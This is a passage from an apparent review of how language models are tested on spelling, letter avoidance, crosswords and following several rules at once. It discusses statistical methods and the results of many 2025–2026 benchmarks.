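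Making many comparisons will eventually produce a "significant" result by chance. If a tester runs 20 independent comparisons between equally good models, the chance that at least one p-value falls below 5% is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of comparisons. With 20 comparisons, the p-value must be below 0.25%, so the difference between A and B above would no longer be significant.

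Larni and colleagues used this correction in 197 comparisons of English words with random strings. Without it, about ten comparisons would have looked significant even if the type of string made no difference. The 25 that remained significant after the correction are therefore hard to explain by chance.

Bonferroni can miss real differences when there are many comparisons. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict because it limits the expected share of false alarms among the results reported as significant, rather than the chance of having any false alarm. It suits a broad search for patterns that the tester plans to check again, while Bonferroni is better for a few firm claims. With either method, the tester should list the comparisons before seeing the results and report how many there were.

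### A reporting template

The entries on the right are invented, for a test of whether a model can write a sentence without a given letter.

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Model and dates | Model X, version 2.1, developer interface, 1–3 December 2026 |
| System prompt | None |
| Tools | Off |
| Reasoning effort | Medium; median of 900 tokens of working text |
| Temperature | Default (not adjustable) |
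| Output budget | 32,000 tokens; 1% of replies reached it |
| Items | 200 unpublished items: 10 forbidden letters, each with the same 20 topics |
| Runs | 10 per item, each in a new conversation |
| Checker | Version 1.3, strict scoring; a hand check of 60 passes and 60 failures found 1 error |
| Labels for the 2,000 replies | 1,800 passed, 120 broke the rule, 50 refused, 20 cut off, 10 unreadable |
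| Average score | 90% (95% interval: 87% to 93%, bootstrap over items) |
| At-least-once score, 10 runs | 98% (95% to 99%) |
| Every-time score, 10 runs | 75% (69% to 80%) |
| Pass rate among completed attempts | 94% |
| Control without the rule | 15% of answers comply |
| Comparison with Model Y | Only X passed every time on 30 items, only Y on 12; p = 0.008 |
| Number of comparisons | 3, planned in advance; Bonferroni threshold 0.017 |
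| Public files | Checker code, 20 sample items and all replies to them |

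## Spelling, counting and avoiding letters: what models get right

By late 2026, leading models in reasoning mode can spell words, build words from letters and fit answers to a pattern with very few mistakes. They are less dependable when they have to avoid a letter, convert a long message letter by letter, or put letters in the right cells of a grid. Researchers have tried the newest models on only some of these tasks, so part of the picture rests on older results:

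| Task | Standing | Strongest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling a text out, or rebuilding it from letters | Solved for short text | GPT-5 (2025) |
| Counting a letter in an ordinary word | Probably solved | Indirect, from GPT-6 Astra (2026) |
| Solving a newspaper crossword | Solved by the best model | GPT-6 Astra (2026) |
| Avoiding a fairly common letter in a short text | Mostly reliable, not solved | GPT-5.5 (2026) |
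| Converting long messages letter by letter | Not solved when last tested | GPT-5 (2025) |
| Listing every word that a set of letters allows | Not solved when last tested | GPT-5-mini (2025) |
| Writing letters into the cells of a grid | Varies greatly between models | 11 model set-ups (2026) |

### Counting letters

For a time, even the largest models counted only two r's in "strawberry". Rabe and colleagues reported that some variants of the question, including ones with made-up words and misspellings, still made leading models fail in November 2025. Adding an r and a parenthesis made Google's Gemini fail. These few failures were hand-picked, so they can't be used to estimate an error rate.

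In January 2026, Rabe and colleagues collected screenshots that they see as evidence that developers had trained recent models on the question of how many r's are in "strawberry". Once developers train on a question, a right answer to it is no longer evidence that the model can count. A model that has memorised "three" may give the same answer for "strawberrry", which has four r's.

Even new test questions can be easy to guess. A letter that occurs in a word usually occurs only once, so a model that always answers "one" could do well on a test that doesn't account for this. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026), a study of models' internal activity, includes counting questions chosen so that the word alone doesn't help a model guess the answer.

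Counting all the letters in a word is a closely related task. Saha, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Crossword Solvers*, gave eight models words that were very likely to be single tokens, and then random strings of the same lengths. Three of the models scored as follows:

| Model | Real words (% correct) | Random strings (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 86.0 | 62.1 |
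| Llama 3 70B | 99.6 | 87.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 99.8 | 98.8 |

Saha and colleagues found random strings harder than words, whereas Larni and colleagues mostly found no difference or the reverse. The choice of words probably explains the different results. Saha and colleagues used single-token words, and a random string of the same length usually takes several tokens. Many of the English words in SyntaxBench were rare and also took several tokens.

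GPT-4 Turbo, an old model without a reasoning mode, could already count the letters of common words almost perfectly. The evidence on whether the models of autumn 2026 can count one particular letter is indirect. GPT-6 Astra can solve cryptic crosswords, which often require rearranging an exact set of letters, so it should be able to count the r's in "strawberry".

### Spelling in practical tasks

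Many ordinary tasks depend on individual characters, though few people need to know how many r's a word has. Hou, Hu and Zhang (2026) tested nine models on ten such tasks in *SubTokenTest*, using a total of 1,700 items. They kept the reasoning in each task simple so that failures would mostly reflect trouble with characters.

The table gives the main scores for five of the models, one of them at two levels of reasoning effort. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 answered without reasoning mode. Scores are the percentage of answers exactly right, except in the rows for text tables and picture comparison.

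| Task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | o4-mini, low effort | o4-mini, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spell a text out as keystrokes | 90 | 99 | 86 | 95 | 95 | 96 |
| Rebuild a text from keystrokes | 0 | 100 | 0 | 94 | 95 | 98 |
| Write and read Morse code and shift ciphers | 25 | 40 | 30 | 43 | 14 | 38 |
| Convert DNA, RNA and protein codes | 32 | 97 | 77 | 85 | 86 | 98 |
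| Restore text with look-alike characters | 79 | 91 | 70 | 77 | 20 | 47 |
| Mask digits in phone and card numbers | 59 | 98 | 54 | 96 | 86 | 88 |
| Line up the columns of a text table (alignment rate) | 21 | 36 | 41 | 24 | 34 | 59 |
| Read a tree drawn in characters | 43 | 96 | 78 | 95 | 83 | 95 |
| Read a map from the game Sokoban | 48 | 98 | 79 | 99 | 74 | 89 |
| Find diagonal lines on a Gomoku board | 34 | 94 | 30 | 81 | 42 | 97 |
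| Find differences between two character pictures (F1 × 100) | 4 | 98 | 7 | 97 | 58 | 95 |

The benefit of writing out intermediate steps is clearest in the keystroke tasks. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 could usually spell out a text, but neither could rebuild one from a log of keystrokes that included backspaces, which requires tracking the text after every key. The reasoning models, which could write these steps down, got at least 94% right.

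GPT-4 and GPT-5 differ in much more than reasoning mode. Running o4-mini at low and high effort gives a fairer comparison because the model stays the same. High effort barely helped with keystrokes, but it raised accuracy from 42% to 97% on diagonal lines in Gomoku, a game in which players try to get five stones in a row. Average token use on the Gomoku task rose from about 2,100 to 13,000.

Longer written reasoning doesn't always help. Hou and colleagues made a small reasoning model, a 7B version of Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, use a fixed number of tokens on the DNA and protein task. Its answers improved as that number rose to about 2,000, then got worse. But the researchers inserted cues such as "Wait" to keep the model going whenever it was about to stop, and it had failed every item in the main test. The result may therefore not apply to a strong model that stops on its own.

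The other small models also did badly. Qwen2.5-32B spelled out 13% of the texts and its reasoning counterpart spelled out 42%, but neither rebuilt any.

GPT-5 scored only 40% on codes and ciphers, but its failed answers were close to correct on average. Across all its answers, the average similarity to the correct ones was 96%, which puts the failed answers at about 93%. Small error rates add up in long messages. A model that converts each letter correctly 99% of the time will get a 100-letter message entirely right only 37% of the time.

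Text tables were the other weak spot. GPT-5 has had several successors since August 2025, and they have probably improved on both scores.

### Finding words from given letters

In the *New York Times* puzzle Spelling Bee, players get seven letters and try to list as many words as they can. Each word must have at least four letters, use only the seven given, and include one particular letter, called the centre letter. Players may use a letter more than once. Tuck and Verma (2025), in *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models*, tested models on 58 consecutive daily puzzles from June and July 2025. (The spelling bee embeddings of Rabe and colleagues have nothing to do with the puzzle.)

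Tuck and Verma tested seven models: five open Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5-mini. Each model ran with reasoning mode off and with it on at three different output budgets, which makes 28 configurations and 1,624 runs. They also had data on the share of players who found each word on the official answer lists, based on more than 10,000 players per puzzle.

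Two scores measure how good a list of words is. Suppose the letters are A, G, I, L, N, O and W, with W in the centre, and the official list has only five words: gown, lawn, wagon, wallow and awning. A model answers gown, lawn, wagon and along. "Along" has no w, so three of the model's four words are right, and its precision is 3/4, or 0.75. It found three of the five words on the list, so its recall is 3/5, or 0.6. F1 combines the two:

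$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.75 \times 0.6}{0.75 + 0.6} \approx 0.67$$

The real lists had 46.7 words on average. These are the results for the best setting of each of the five strongest models:

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | Words listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 34.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 30.4 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.80 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 12.7 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 11.2 |
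| Qwen3 14B | 0.77 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 10.6 |

Precision is the better measure of whether a model obeyed the letter rules, but it can be too low. The puzzle's editors choose which words to accept, so a word can satisfy every letter rule and still count as wrong. At least 89% of GPT-5-mini's words obeyed the rules, and the true figure is probably higher.

Recall was low largely because the models' lists were short. GPT-5-mini listed 34.4 words per puzzle, which could cover only about 74% of the official list even if every word were right. Qwen3 32B's lists could cover at most 27%. The models may have been unable to find more words, or they may have stopped early. The prompt asked for as many words as possible but didn't give the total.

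Reasoning mode improved precision more than recall in all five Qwen models. In the smallest, precision rose by 0.45 and recall by 0.08, which suggests that the model used its reasoning mainly to reject bad candidates. A larger reasoning budget helped GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 but made Qwen3 14B worse.

Long words were harder for both GPT-5-mini and people. GPT-5-mini found 76% of the four-letter words and 52% of those with seven or more letters, while people found 88% and 69%.

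The most striking result concerns easy words that the models missed. Tuck and Verma list ten, including these:

| Word | Players who found it | Model runs that missed it | Puzzles that included it |
|---|---|---|---|
| data | 93% | 89% | 5 |
| poop | 93% | 89% | 5 |
| toon | 94% | 89% | 4 |
| loll | 85% | 97% | 5 |
| acai | 86% | 95% | 7 |
| innie | 81% | 100% | 3 |

Tuck and Verma conclude that models are more likely to produce typical-looking words, which would be a form of fluent guessing. In their view, a spelling like d-a-t-a or p-o-o-p is an unusual sequence of letters, so a model gives it a low probability even though the word is valid.

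Part of the effect comes from averaging. The miss rates cover all 28 configurations, 20 of which are Qwen models that missed most words of any kind. In Tuck and Verma's word-length figures, the seven models together missed about 57% of four-letter words, so that is roughly the baseline for "data". It may be higher if those figures leave out the weaker settings.

But averaging can't explain everything, because "data" was harder than other short words even for the better models. It was an answer in five puzzles, and models found it in about 15 of 140 runs. GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 had 40 of those runs. Even if all 15 successes were theirs, they would have found "data" only 38% of the time, compared with about 70% to 75% for four-letter words in general.

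An unusual spelling is not the most obvious candidate. "Data" is an extremely common word, and most models read it as a single token, so it is hard to see why its letters would make it improbable. Several other explanations deserve a test:

- **Repeated letters.** All ten of the words use some letter at least twice. The prompt allowed this, but a model may have treated the puzzle as an anagram in which each letter is available once.
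- **The prompt's advice.** It told models to "start with the center letter and build words around it". A model that took this to mean the first letter would never reach "data" when the centre letter was t.
- **Common words only.** The prompt also asked for common American words that the model was confident it would find in a standard dictionary. This could rule out "innie" and "acai", though not "data".
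- **Practice.** "Acai" was an answer in seven of the 58 puzzles, so a regular player would have met it about once every eight days. The players' success rates partly reflect experience with the game.

A tester could separate the first explanation from Tuck and Verma's by comparing words of the same length and frequency. "Wall" and "tell" have repeated letters but look normal. If models miss them too, the problem is the repetition. The tester could also show a model the seven letters and ask whether "data" is a valid answer. A yes would mean that the model can apply the rule but failed to produce the word.

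Words that were harder for people tended slightly to be harder for models too. The correlation was between 0.24 and 0.38, depending on the model, so difficulty for people accounts for at most about 14% of the variation in difficulty for models.

The study included no frontier models, and the strongest models it tested were small ones from 2025. Larger current models would surely find more words, but it is not known how close they would come to a complete list.

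### Avoiding a letter

A lipogram, a text that avoids a chosen letter, is a harder test than a single word because one slip anywhere breaks the rule. The best-known English example is *Gadsby*, a 1939 novel of more than 50,000 words written to avoid the letter e. Its author, Ernest Vincent Wright, tied down the e key on his typewriter, but a few e's still got through.

Roush, Basu and colleagues (2023), in *Most Language Models can be Poets too*, trained GPT-2, an early language model, further on *Gadsby* and other book-length works without the letter e. Its error rate fell from 28.2% to 0.5% after five passes through the books and to 0.3% after twenty. If the error rate is the share of words containing an e, a novel as long as *Gadsby* would still have about 150 such words at 0.3%. The rate reached zero only when software blocked every token containing the letter. The experiment tested imitation,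 because GPT-2 learned from examples rather than from a stated rule.

Balasubramanian, Gokulakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Gatsby without the 'E'*, used larger models to rewrite F. Scott Fitzgerald's *The Great Gatsby* as a lipogram. The final text contains no e, but this is again because software blocked tokens containing the letter. When the researchers simply told the models to "rewrite the text without using the letter e", the models often deleted the e's and left misspelled words. The researchers then changed the prompt to forbid "any words containing the letter 'e'", which describes the task more clearly.

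The best version came from Llama 3 8B, a small open model. A grammar checker found about as many mistakes in it as in the original, but it lost some of the original's meaning. In the lipogram, the narrator advises his father about criticising people, instead of receiving that advice from him as in the novel. He also comes back to India, whereas Fitzgerald's narrator "came back from the East".

Another model measured meaning by comparing each paragraph with the original, on a scale where 1 means identical. Llama 3's version scored 0.71. Deleting every e scored 0.61, so text that nobody would accept as a proper rewrite can still score fairly high.

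They also tried banning each of the other letters and report that banning u, or any rarer letter, hardly affected the meaning. Their sample for u is Fitzgerald's sentence unchanged, with "you" and "just" still in it. This may be a misprint, but an unchanged sentence would score perfectly on meaning, so they should have used a checker to confirm that each text obeyed its ban.

The best evidence on whether newer models obey a letter ban stated in the prompt comes from Vasileva. GPT-5.5 broke the forbidden-letter rule 58 times, while DeepSeek V4 Pro broke it 628 times. The models received essentially the same items, so each must have faced the rule at least about 628 times, and GPT-5.5 failed at most about 9% of those tests.

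That is good but far from perfect, and the task was easier than avoiding e, because the texts were short and Vasileva's usual range of banned letters leaves out e. Most items did also include other rules, but Vasileva found that adding rules had little effect on compliance with this one.

DeepSeek's total also overstates its trouble with letters. The model often left out the answer tags and needed a longer output, so many of its failures may have been unrelated to spelling.

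A current test should therefore ban only the letter e, in sentences and in longer passages. We can also learn about how models work from where the forbidden letter appears in a text.

### Fitting crossword slots

A crossword answer must match its clue, have the right length, and agree with the letters of the answers that cross it. The last two are explicit rules that a program can check, and the clue tests whether the model has also found the right word.

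Saha and colleagues tested GPT-4 Turbo on single clues, giving it the length of the answer and some of the letters:

| Letters supplied | *New York Times* clues (% right) | Cryptic clues (% right) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41 | 19 |
| 25% | 60 | 34 |
| 50% | 76 | 53 |

The model made good use of the letters, but its answers were the wrong length for 17% of the *New York Times* clues and 26% of the cryptic ones. Yet it had counted the letters of common words almost perfectly when asked to. Evidently, being able to count a word's letters doesn't ensure that a model will use the count when choosing an answer. Some of these answers may have been deliberate best guesses, given when the model could produce a word with the right meaning but not one that also fitted.

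Saha and colleagues got much better results by adding a search program that collected answers from the model, kept the largest group that fitted together, and asked the model again with those letters in place. On 100 of the easy puzzles that the *New York Times* prints on Mondays, this method filled in 93% of the letters correctly and solved 48 without a mistake.

In *CulturalCrosswords*, Saxton-Knight, Saxton-Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 11 current models with web search and code switched off. They built 53 crosswords in 42 languages from riddles about local culture and gave each model the same clues in several forms.

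On clues with more than one good answer, stating the lengths increased the share of answers that matched the official solution by 22.8 percentage points. The gain was only 8.4 points when the alternatives also counted as correct, so much of the improvement came from choosing a form that fitted. For example, GPT-5.5 changed "Coca-Cola" to "Coke" once it knew the length. Such changes are useful in a test of rule-following because the model already knew the answer and the new rule changed how it wrote it.

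Showing the models how the answers crossed had a similar effect. When the models were given the answer lengths but not the layout, both answers were complete and had the right length at 81% of the crossings, and they agreed on the shared letter at 62%. With the crossword layout, those figures were 75% and 72%. Among crossings where both answers had the right length, agreement rose from about 76% to about 96%. Although the answers fit each other more often, matches with the official solution rose by only 2.8 points.

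The treatment of incomplete replies affected the scores just as much. Agreement rose from 53.0% to 60.1% of all crossings in *CulturalRiddles* (2026), an earlier study of the same 53 grids, and from 61.8% to 71.5% in *CulturalCrosswords*. Most of the difference is probably because Saxton-Knight and colleagues had rerun 322 incomplete replies from Claude models.

Writing the answers into a grid turned out to be a separate skill. These are the percentages of answers that matched the solution when models saw the crossword and returned either a list or a completed grid:

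| Model | List of answers | Completed grid |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 82.6 | 80.4 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 75.6 | 5.4 |

GPT-6 Astra did best on grids, with 88.3%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored zero because it replied to all 53 grid tasks in prose. The grid and list formats had different instructions, so the gap between them for Gemini 3.7 Flash may not be entirely due to the difficulty of placing letters. Still, a tester who wants to know whether a model can solve the clues should ask for a list.

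Cryptic crosswords are a tougher test of spelling. Each clue combines a definition with instructions for assembling the answer. In "Silent, confused, pay attention (6)", "confused" signals an anagram of "silent", and the answer is "listen", which means "pay attention". British grids also leave 40% to 50% of each word's letters without a crossing answer to confirm them.

Chatterjee (2026), in *Darmok*, gave four models the seven puzzles from the *Times* Crossword Championship of October 2026, an annual contest for the best human solvers. Each model received a whole puzzle in one prompt and tried it three times:

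| Model | Perfect grids (of 21) | What went wrong in the other runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 21 | Nothing |
| Claude Fable 5 | 19 | 2 refusals by a safety filter |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 | 3 timeouts, 1 server error, 1 grid with 29 of 30 clues right |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 15 | 6 runs used up the output budget |

Astra's median time was 4 minutes 32 seconds. The human champion took 10 minutes 5 seconds on the final puzzle. The contest used new puzzles and took place a month after Astra's release, so Astra can't have memorised the solutions.

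Of the 84 runs, 71 produced an entirely correct grid, 12 produced no grid, and one produced a grid that wasn't entirely correct. Two years earlier, GPT-4 Turbo solved fewer than one in five cryptic clues, although it saw each clue on its own, without crossing answers to help.

Astra's perfect score comes from only seven puzzles. By Chatterjee's calculation, a model that failed as many as a third of such puzzles could still have solved all seven by luck. Astra was much slower on a harder type of cryptic with rarer words. In 17 of 20 runs, it hadn't finished by the time Chatterjee's own system, which combines several models, had completed its clue-by-clue work.

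## Several rules at once

A model that almost always follows a single rule can still fail many prompts that combine several. Suppose it follows each rule 95% of the time, and breaking one rule doesn't change its chance of breaking another. It would then follow two rules at once in 90% of its answers (0.95 × 0.95) and eight at once in only 66% ($0.95^8$). To follow all eight 90% of the time, it would have to follow each one 98.7% of the time.

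| Pass rate for each rule | 2 rules | 4 rules | 8 rules | 12 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 81% | 66% | 43% | 28% |
| 95% | 90% | 81% | 66% | 54% |
| 99% | 98% | 96% | 92% | 89% |

The table holds only if failures are independent. With eight rules, each broken in 5% of answers, 40% of answers would break a rule and 60% would pass if no answer broke more than one. If the same answers broke all eight rules, 95% would pass. Independent failures give 66%, close to the bottom of that range.

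A test therefore has to measure the all-rules pass rate directly, alongside the per-rule pass rate. Take $m$ items with $k$ rules each, and let $s_{ij}$ be 1 if the answer to item $i$ meets rule $j$ and 0 if it doesn't. Then

$$\text{all-rules pass rate} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\prod_{j=1}^{k} s_{ij} \qquad\qquad \text{per-rule pass rate} = \frac{1}{mk}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{k} s_{ij}$$

The product is 1 only if every rule in the item is met. With one rule per item, the two rates are the same.

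### Up to twelve rules

Vasileva's test, which combines up to twelve of its 36 rule types in one item, shows how quickly both rates fall. One example asks for an essay on renewable energy in three paragraphs, without the letter e, with no word longer than eight letters, and with the words "solar", "carbon" and "wind". Fifteen models answered 4,527 items, and programs made 369,753 checks without any help from a model judge. Setting aside the deliberately impossible items leaves 314,108 checks, which gave these averages:

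| Rules in the item | Per-rule pass rate | All-rules pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.7% | 70.7% |
| 8 | 40.7% | 5.7% |
| 12 | 29.2% | 1.4% |

A simple formula describes the per-rule rate for an item with $k$ rules:

$$72.0\% \times 0.922^{\,k-1}$$

Each added rule cuts the rate by about 8% of its previous value. Vasileva fitted the formula to items with one to eight rules, and it then predicted the rates for nine to twelve rules with an average error of 0.2 percentage points. The all-rules rate falls much faster, by nearly a third with each added rule.

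The averages cover very different models. This table shows the smallest number of rules at which each model's all-rules rate was below 50%:

| Rules | Models |
|---|---|
| 7 | GPT-5.5 |
| 6 | Claude 4.7 Opus |
| 4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| 3 | Claude 4.6 Opus, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| 2 | GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 3.1 405B, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen 3 235B, Grok 4.1 |
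| 1 | Kimi K2.6 |

Few users would call a model reliable if it failed half the time. Vasileva's estimate that GPT-5.5 could handle about six rules with a target of 90% can't be right, because its per-rule rate at six rules was 85.8% and the all-rules rate can't exceed the per-rule rate. At two rules, its per-rule rate was 96.0%, so its all-rules rate must be at least 92%. The limit for a 90% target is therefore between two and five rules.

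Tables that pool items of different lengths can also mislead. DeepSeek V4 Pro scores 22.4% overall both for individual rules met and for items with every rule met, as if it always met either all of an item's rules or none. Vasileva attributes this to missing answer tags, which made all of an item's rules fail together. That is part of the explanation, but the two averages also weight items differently. A twelve-rule item counts twelve times in the per-rule figure and once in the all-rules figure, so the difficult long items lower the per-rule figure more. At twelve rules, DeepSeek still met 11.6% of the individual rules but hardly ever met all twelve.

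### Which rules suffer most

Rules about the structure of the whole text lost ground about twice as fast as rules about particular words and letters, relative to how well models did on each rule alone. These are some of the average pass rates:

| Rule | Alone | Across all items |
|---|---|---|
| Exact number of paragraphs | 100% | 40% |
| Exact number of sentences | 100% | 54% |
| Each sentence starts with the last word of the one before | 86% | 30% |
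| First words of sentences in alphabetical order | 91% | 44% |
| No word used twice | 47% | 28% |
| Include certain words | 98% | 80% |
| No digits | 99% | 83% |
| Avoid a certain word | 98% | 90% |
| Avoid a certain letter | 47% | 51% |

Vasileva suggests that compliance falls fastest for rules that a model must track throughout the text. The evidence is a comparison of strict scores with scores that give partial credit. A large gap between the two means that a model often nearly complied, for instance by writing 48 words instead of 50. Compliance tended to fall faster for rules with larger gaps, with a correlation of about 0.58.

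The letter ban doesn't fit this explanation well. A model has to avoid the letter in every word, and the gap between the two scores was one of the largest in the test, yet the ban's pass rate was 45% in items with eight or more rules, barely below the 47% when it was the only rule. The partial score may be a poor guide here, because a long text that contains the forbidden letter once gets nearly full credit, whether the model was tracking the rule or happened to write a text in which that letter was rare.

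### Are the failures independent?

Vasileva concludes that failures are nearly independent, so the all-rules rate should be roughly the product of the individual rates. The headline numbers seem to contradict this. With eight rules, the average per-rule rate was 40.7%, which would imply an all-rules rate of about 0.08% ($0.407^8$). The measured rate was 5.7%, about 70 times as high.

Part of the gap comes from averaging over unequal models. If one model meets each rule 90% of the time and another 10%, with independent failures in both, the first passes 66% of four-rule items and the second almost none, for an average of 33%. If the per-rule rates were averaged first, the result would be 50%, and the predicted pass rate would be $0.5^4$, or 6%.

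If we apply the same correction to the real data, raising each of the 15 models' rates at eight rules to the eighth power before averaging, we get about 1.5%. That is closer to 5.7% than 0.08% was, but most of the gap remains unexplained.

The rest of the gap has to come from differences between items. Passes must cluster in the same items, either because easy rules tend to appear together or because something, such as a refusal or a missing answer tag, makes a whole answer fail at once. Differences in difficulty between rules aren't enough on their own. Suppose half the rules in a pool have a 90% pass rate and half have 10%, and each item draws two at random. A quarter of the items get two easy rules and pass 81% of the time, half get one of each and pass 9% of the time, and a quarter get two hard ones and pass 1% of the time. The average is 25%, exactly the $0.5^2$ expected from the average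 pass rate of 50%.

This bunching also appears within single models. On items with six rules, GPT-5.5 followed each rule 85.8% of the time on average. If its failures were independent, it would have followed all six rules on 40% of the items, but it did so on at least half. On items with five rules, Claude 4.7 Opus would have followed all five on 33% of the items if its failures were independent, but it also did so on at least half.

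Vasileva's own evidence for independence is the correlation between pairs of rules, measured by phi. Phi is 1 if two rules always pass or fail together, 0 if there is no connection, and negative if passing one tends to go with failing the other. Vasileva calculated it separately for each model and each number of rules, which avoids the averaging problem, and took the median across models. For 601 pairs of rule types, the mean was only +0.067, and just over half the pairs were within 0.05 of zero.

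The few strong correlations have a mechanical cause. An acrostic that spells a five-letter word requires five sentences, so an answer with six sentences fails both the acrostic and a rule that asks for five sentences. The phi correlation between these two rules was about 0.50.

The correlations are certainly small, but I think they are weaker evidence of independence than they appear, for three reasons:

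- **Small correlations add up.** Eight rules make 28 pairs. In a standard statistical model where every pair has a correlation of 0.067, GPT-5.5's per-rule rate at six rules would give an all-rules rate of about 46% instead of 40%.
- **Unequal rules can't have a high phi.** If one rule passes 90% of the time and another 10%, phi can't exceed 0.11, even if every answer that meets the hard rule also meets the easy one.
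- **The samples are thin.** When an item draws four rules from 36, a given pair turns up in fewer than 1% of items, so many of the separate estimates rest on a handful of answers.

A cleaner test comes from Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025), in *When Instructions Multiply*. They took 216 writing tasks from IFEval and gave each one between one and ten compatible rules, so the task stayed the same as the number of rules grew. They then tried to predict the all-rules rate of six models, including GPT-4o, by multiplying the pass rates of the rules involved. They did this twice, with different inputs:

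| Pass rates used in the product | Average error with 5 rules | Average error with 10 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Each rule tested alone | 21 points | 34 points |
| Each rule tested alongside the same number of others | 4 points | 2 points |

Multiplying the rates for individual rules works well if those rates come from the same model, the same types of rules, and prompts with the same number of rules. The two-point error is a little less impressive than it looks, because the actual rates were low. In one comparison, the rate of following every rule was 57% with five rules and 21% with ten.

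That comparison also shows that the choice of checker matters more as rules accumulate, because a judge that misses violations can hide most of the decline. When GPT-4o rather than a program judged the answers, the same two rates were 82% and 66%.

### Rules that make each other harder

The large errors in the first row of the table occur because models follow a rule less often when it comes with others. Vasileva attributes the drop in pass rates to separate failures adding up, not to interference between rules, but the per-rule rates in the same study don't support that. GPT-5.5 met 98.4% of rules when it had only one to follow. If that rate had held, it would have passed about 89% of seven-rule items. Instead, its per-rule rate with seven rules was 83.8%, and it passed fewer than half of the items. Most of its losses came from rules being harder to follow alongside others, although refusals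 and cut-off answers may account for some of that.

To detect interference between two rules, a tester has to compare how often a model meets one rule with and without the other. The pairwise correlations can't show interference, because phi uses only answers that had to meet both rules. If each rule makes the other harder, both pass rates fall, but failures on one rule can still be independent of failures on the other.

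*Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy, 2025) gives conflict a bigger role. In its test of up to ten instructions, growing tension between instructions was an important factor in the decline, and a score for the amount of conflict in a prompt helped explain the trends. This account fits Vasileva's results better than it may seem to, because instructions that don't contradict each other can still be hard to follow together. For example, an answer can start each sentence with the last word of the previous one, and it can put the first words of its sentences in alphabetical order, but doing both is much harder than doing either alone.

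Harada and colleagues found an extreme drop in a second test, in which models wrote Python code under up to six style rules. When the line-length limit was the only rule, Gemini 1.5 Pro followed it 99% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 97%. With five other rules in the prompt, the rates fell to 20% and 2%. One of those rules required a licence notice, and its long paragraphs may have broken the limit. If so, the drop had little to do with a general shortage of capacity.

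Testing whether the number of rules alone affects performance requires rules that don't interfere with each other. LIFT-Bench comes close, because most of its rules apply to only one section of a document. Goldstein and colleagues kept the number of rules in one section the same and added rules to the others. Each step up in the number of rules per section elsewhere lowered the unchanged section's score by an average of 0.4% for Kimi K3 and Claude Opus 4.8, 0.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 1.5% for GPT-5.5, and 5.5% for GPT-5 nano, a small model. Adding rules evidently hurts weak models even when the rules don't interfere, but has little effect on strong ones.

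### How far to trust the thresholds

Vasileva's results could be read to mean that the best models can follow about six rules at once. Vasileva notes that this is close to classic estimates of human working memory, such as seven items plus or minus two, but does not claim a shared mechanism.

I would give the resemblance no weight. The threshold depends on how hard the rules are, and Vasileva had tuned them to be neither too easy nor too hard. If failures are independent, a model that meets each rule 80% of the time will meet all of them less than half the time once there are four rules. A model that meets each rule 99% of the time doesn't fall below half until there are 69.

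The small output budget and frequent refusals described earlier also lowered several models' scores. Vasileva excluded the 340 items that a safety filter blocked for Claude 4.7 Opus from its score, but counted GPT-5.2's own refusals as failures.

Vasileva accepts another objection, that nobody needs a text that meets twelve such rules, and describes the upper end of the range as a stress test, since real systems typically combine two to six main requirements. But the decline also occurs outside artificial combinations. *SWE-IF* (2025), a test of coding with added instructions, found that most advanced models met all the instructions less than half the time once there were three or more. *AGENTIF* (2025) used realistic instructions for AI agents, averaging 1,723 words and about 12 rules, and found that models rarely followed the longest ones perfectly.

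Finally, the models in Vasileva's test are no longer the strongest available. LIFT-Bench includes some newer ones. On short documents, raising the number of rules per section from the lowest level to the highest reduced Claude Fable 5's score from 0.92 to 0.81, GPT-5.6 Sol's from 0.95 to 0.92, and GPT-5 nano's from 0.71 to 0.47. These scores are weighted shares of the rules met, not the share of documents that met every rule.

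### Rules spread over a conversation

ComplexIF, by Xu and colleagues, has fewer rules per task but a more natural setting. In each of its 1,245 program-checked tasks, a user talks with an assistant for four to ten turns and states one to three rules along the way. The model writes only the last reply, which has to follow all the rules. The rules come from IFBench, whose rule types are deliberately hard.

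| Pass rate (%) | 1 rule | 2 rules | 3 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| All rules, average of 14 models | 33.4 | 20.5 | 12.5 |
| Per rule, average of 14 models | 33.4 | 40.1 | 37.6 |
| All rules, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.3 | 42.5 | 31.6 |
| Per rule, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.3 | 63.9 | 60.5 |
| All rules, Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.7 | 27.6 | 15.3 |
| Per rule, Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.7 | 46.9 | 42.3 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro did best but passed only 48.4% of all tasks. Twelve of the 14 models passed about a third as often with three rules as with one, whether their single-rule pass rate was 16% or 41%. The two Gemini models passed about half as often. The nine open models ran with reasoning mode off or at medium effort, while the others had it on, so the table is not a fair comparison of the two groups.

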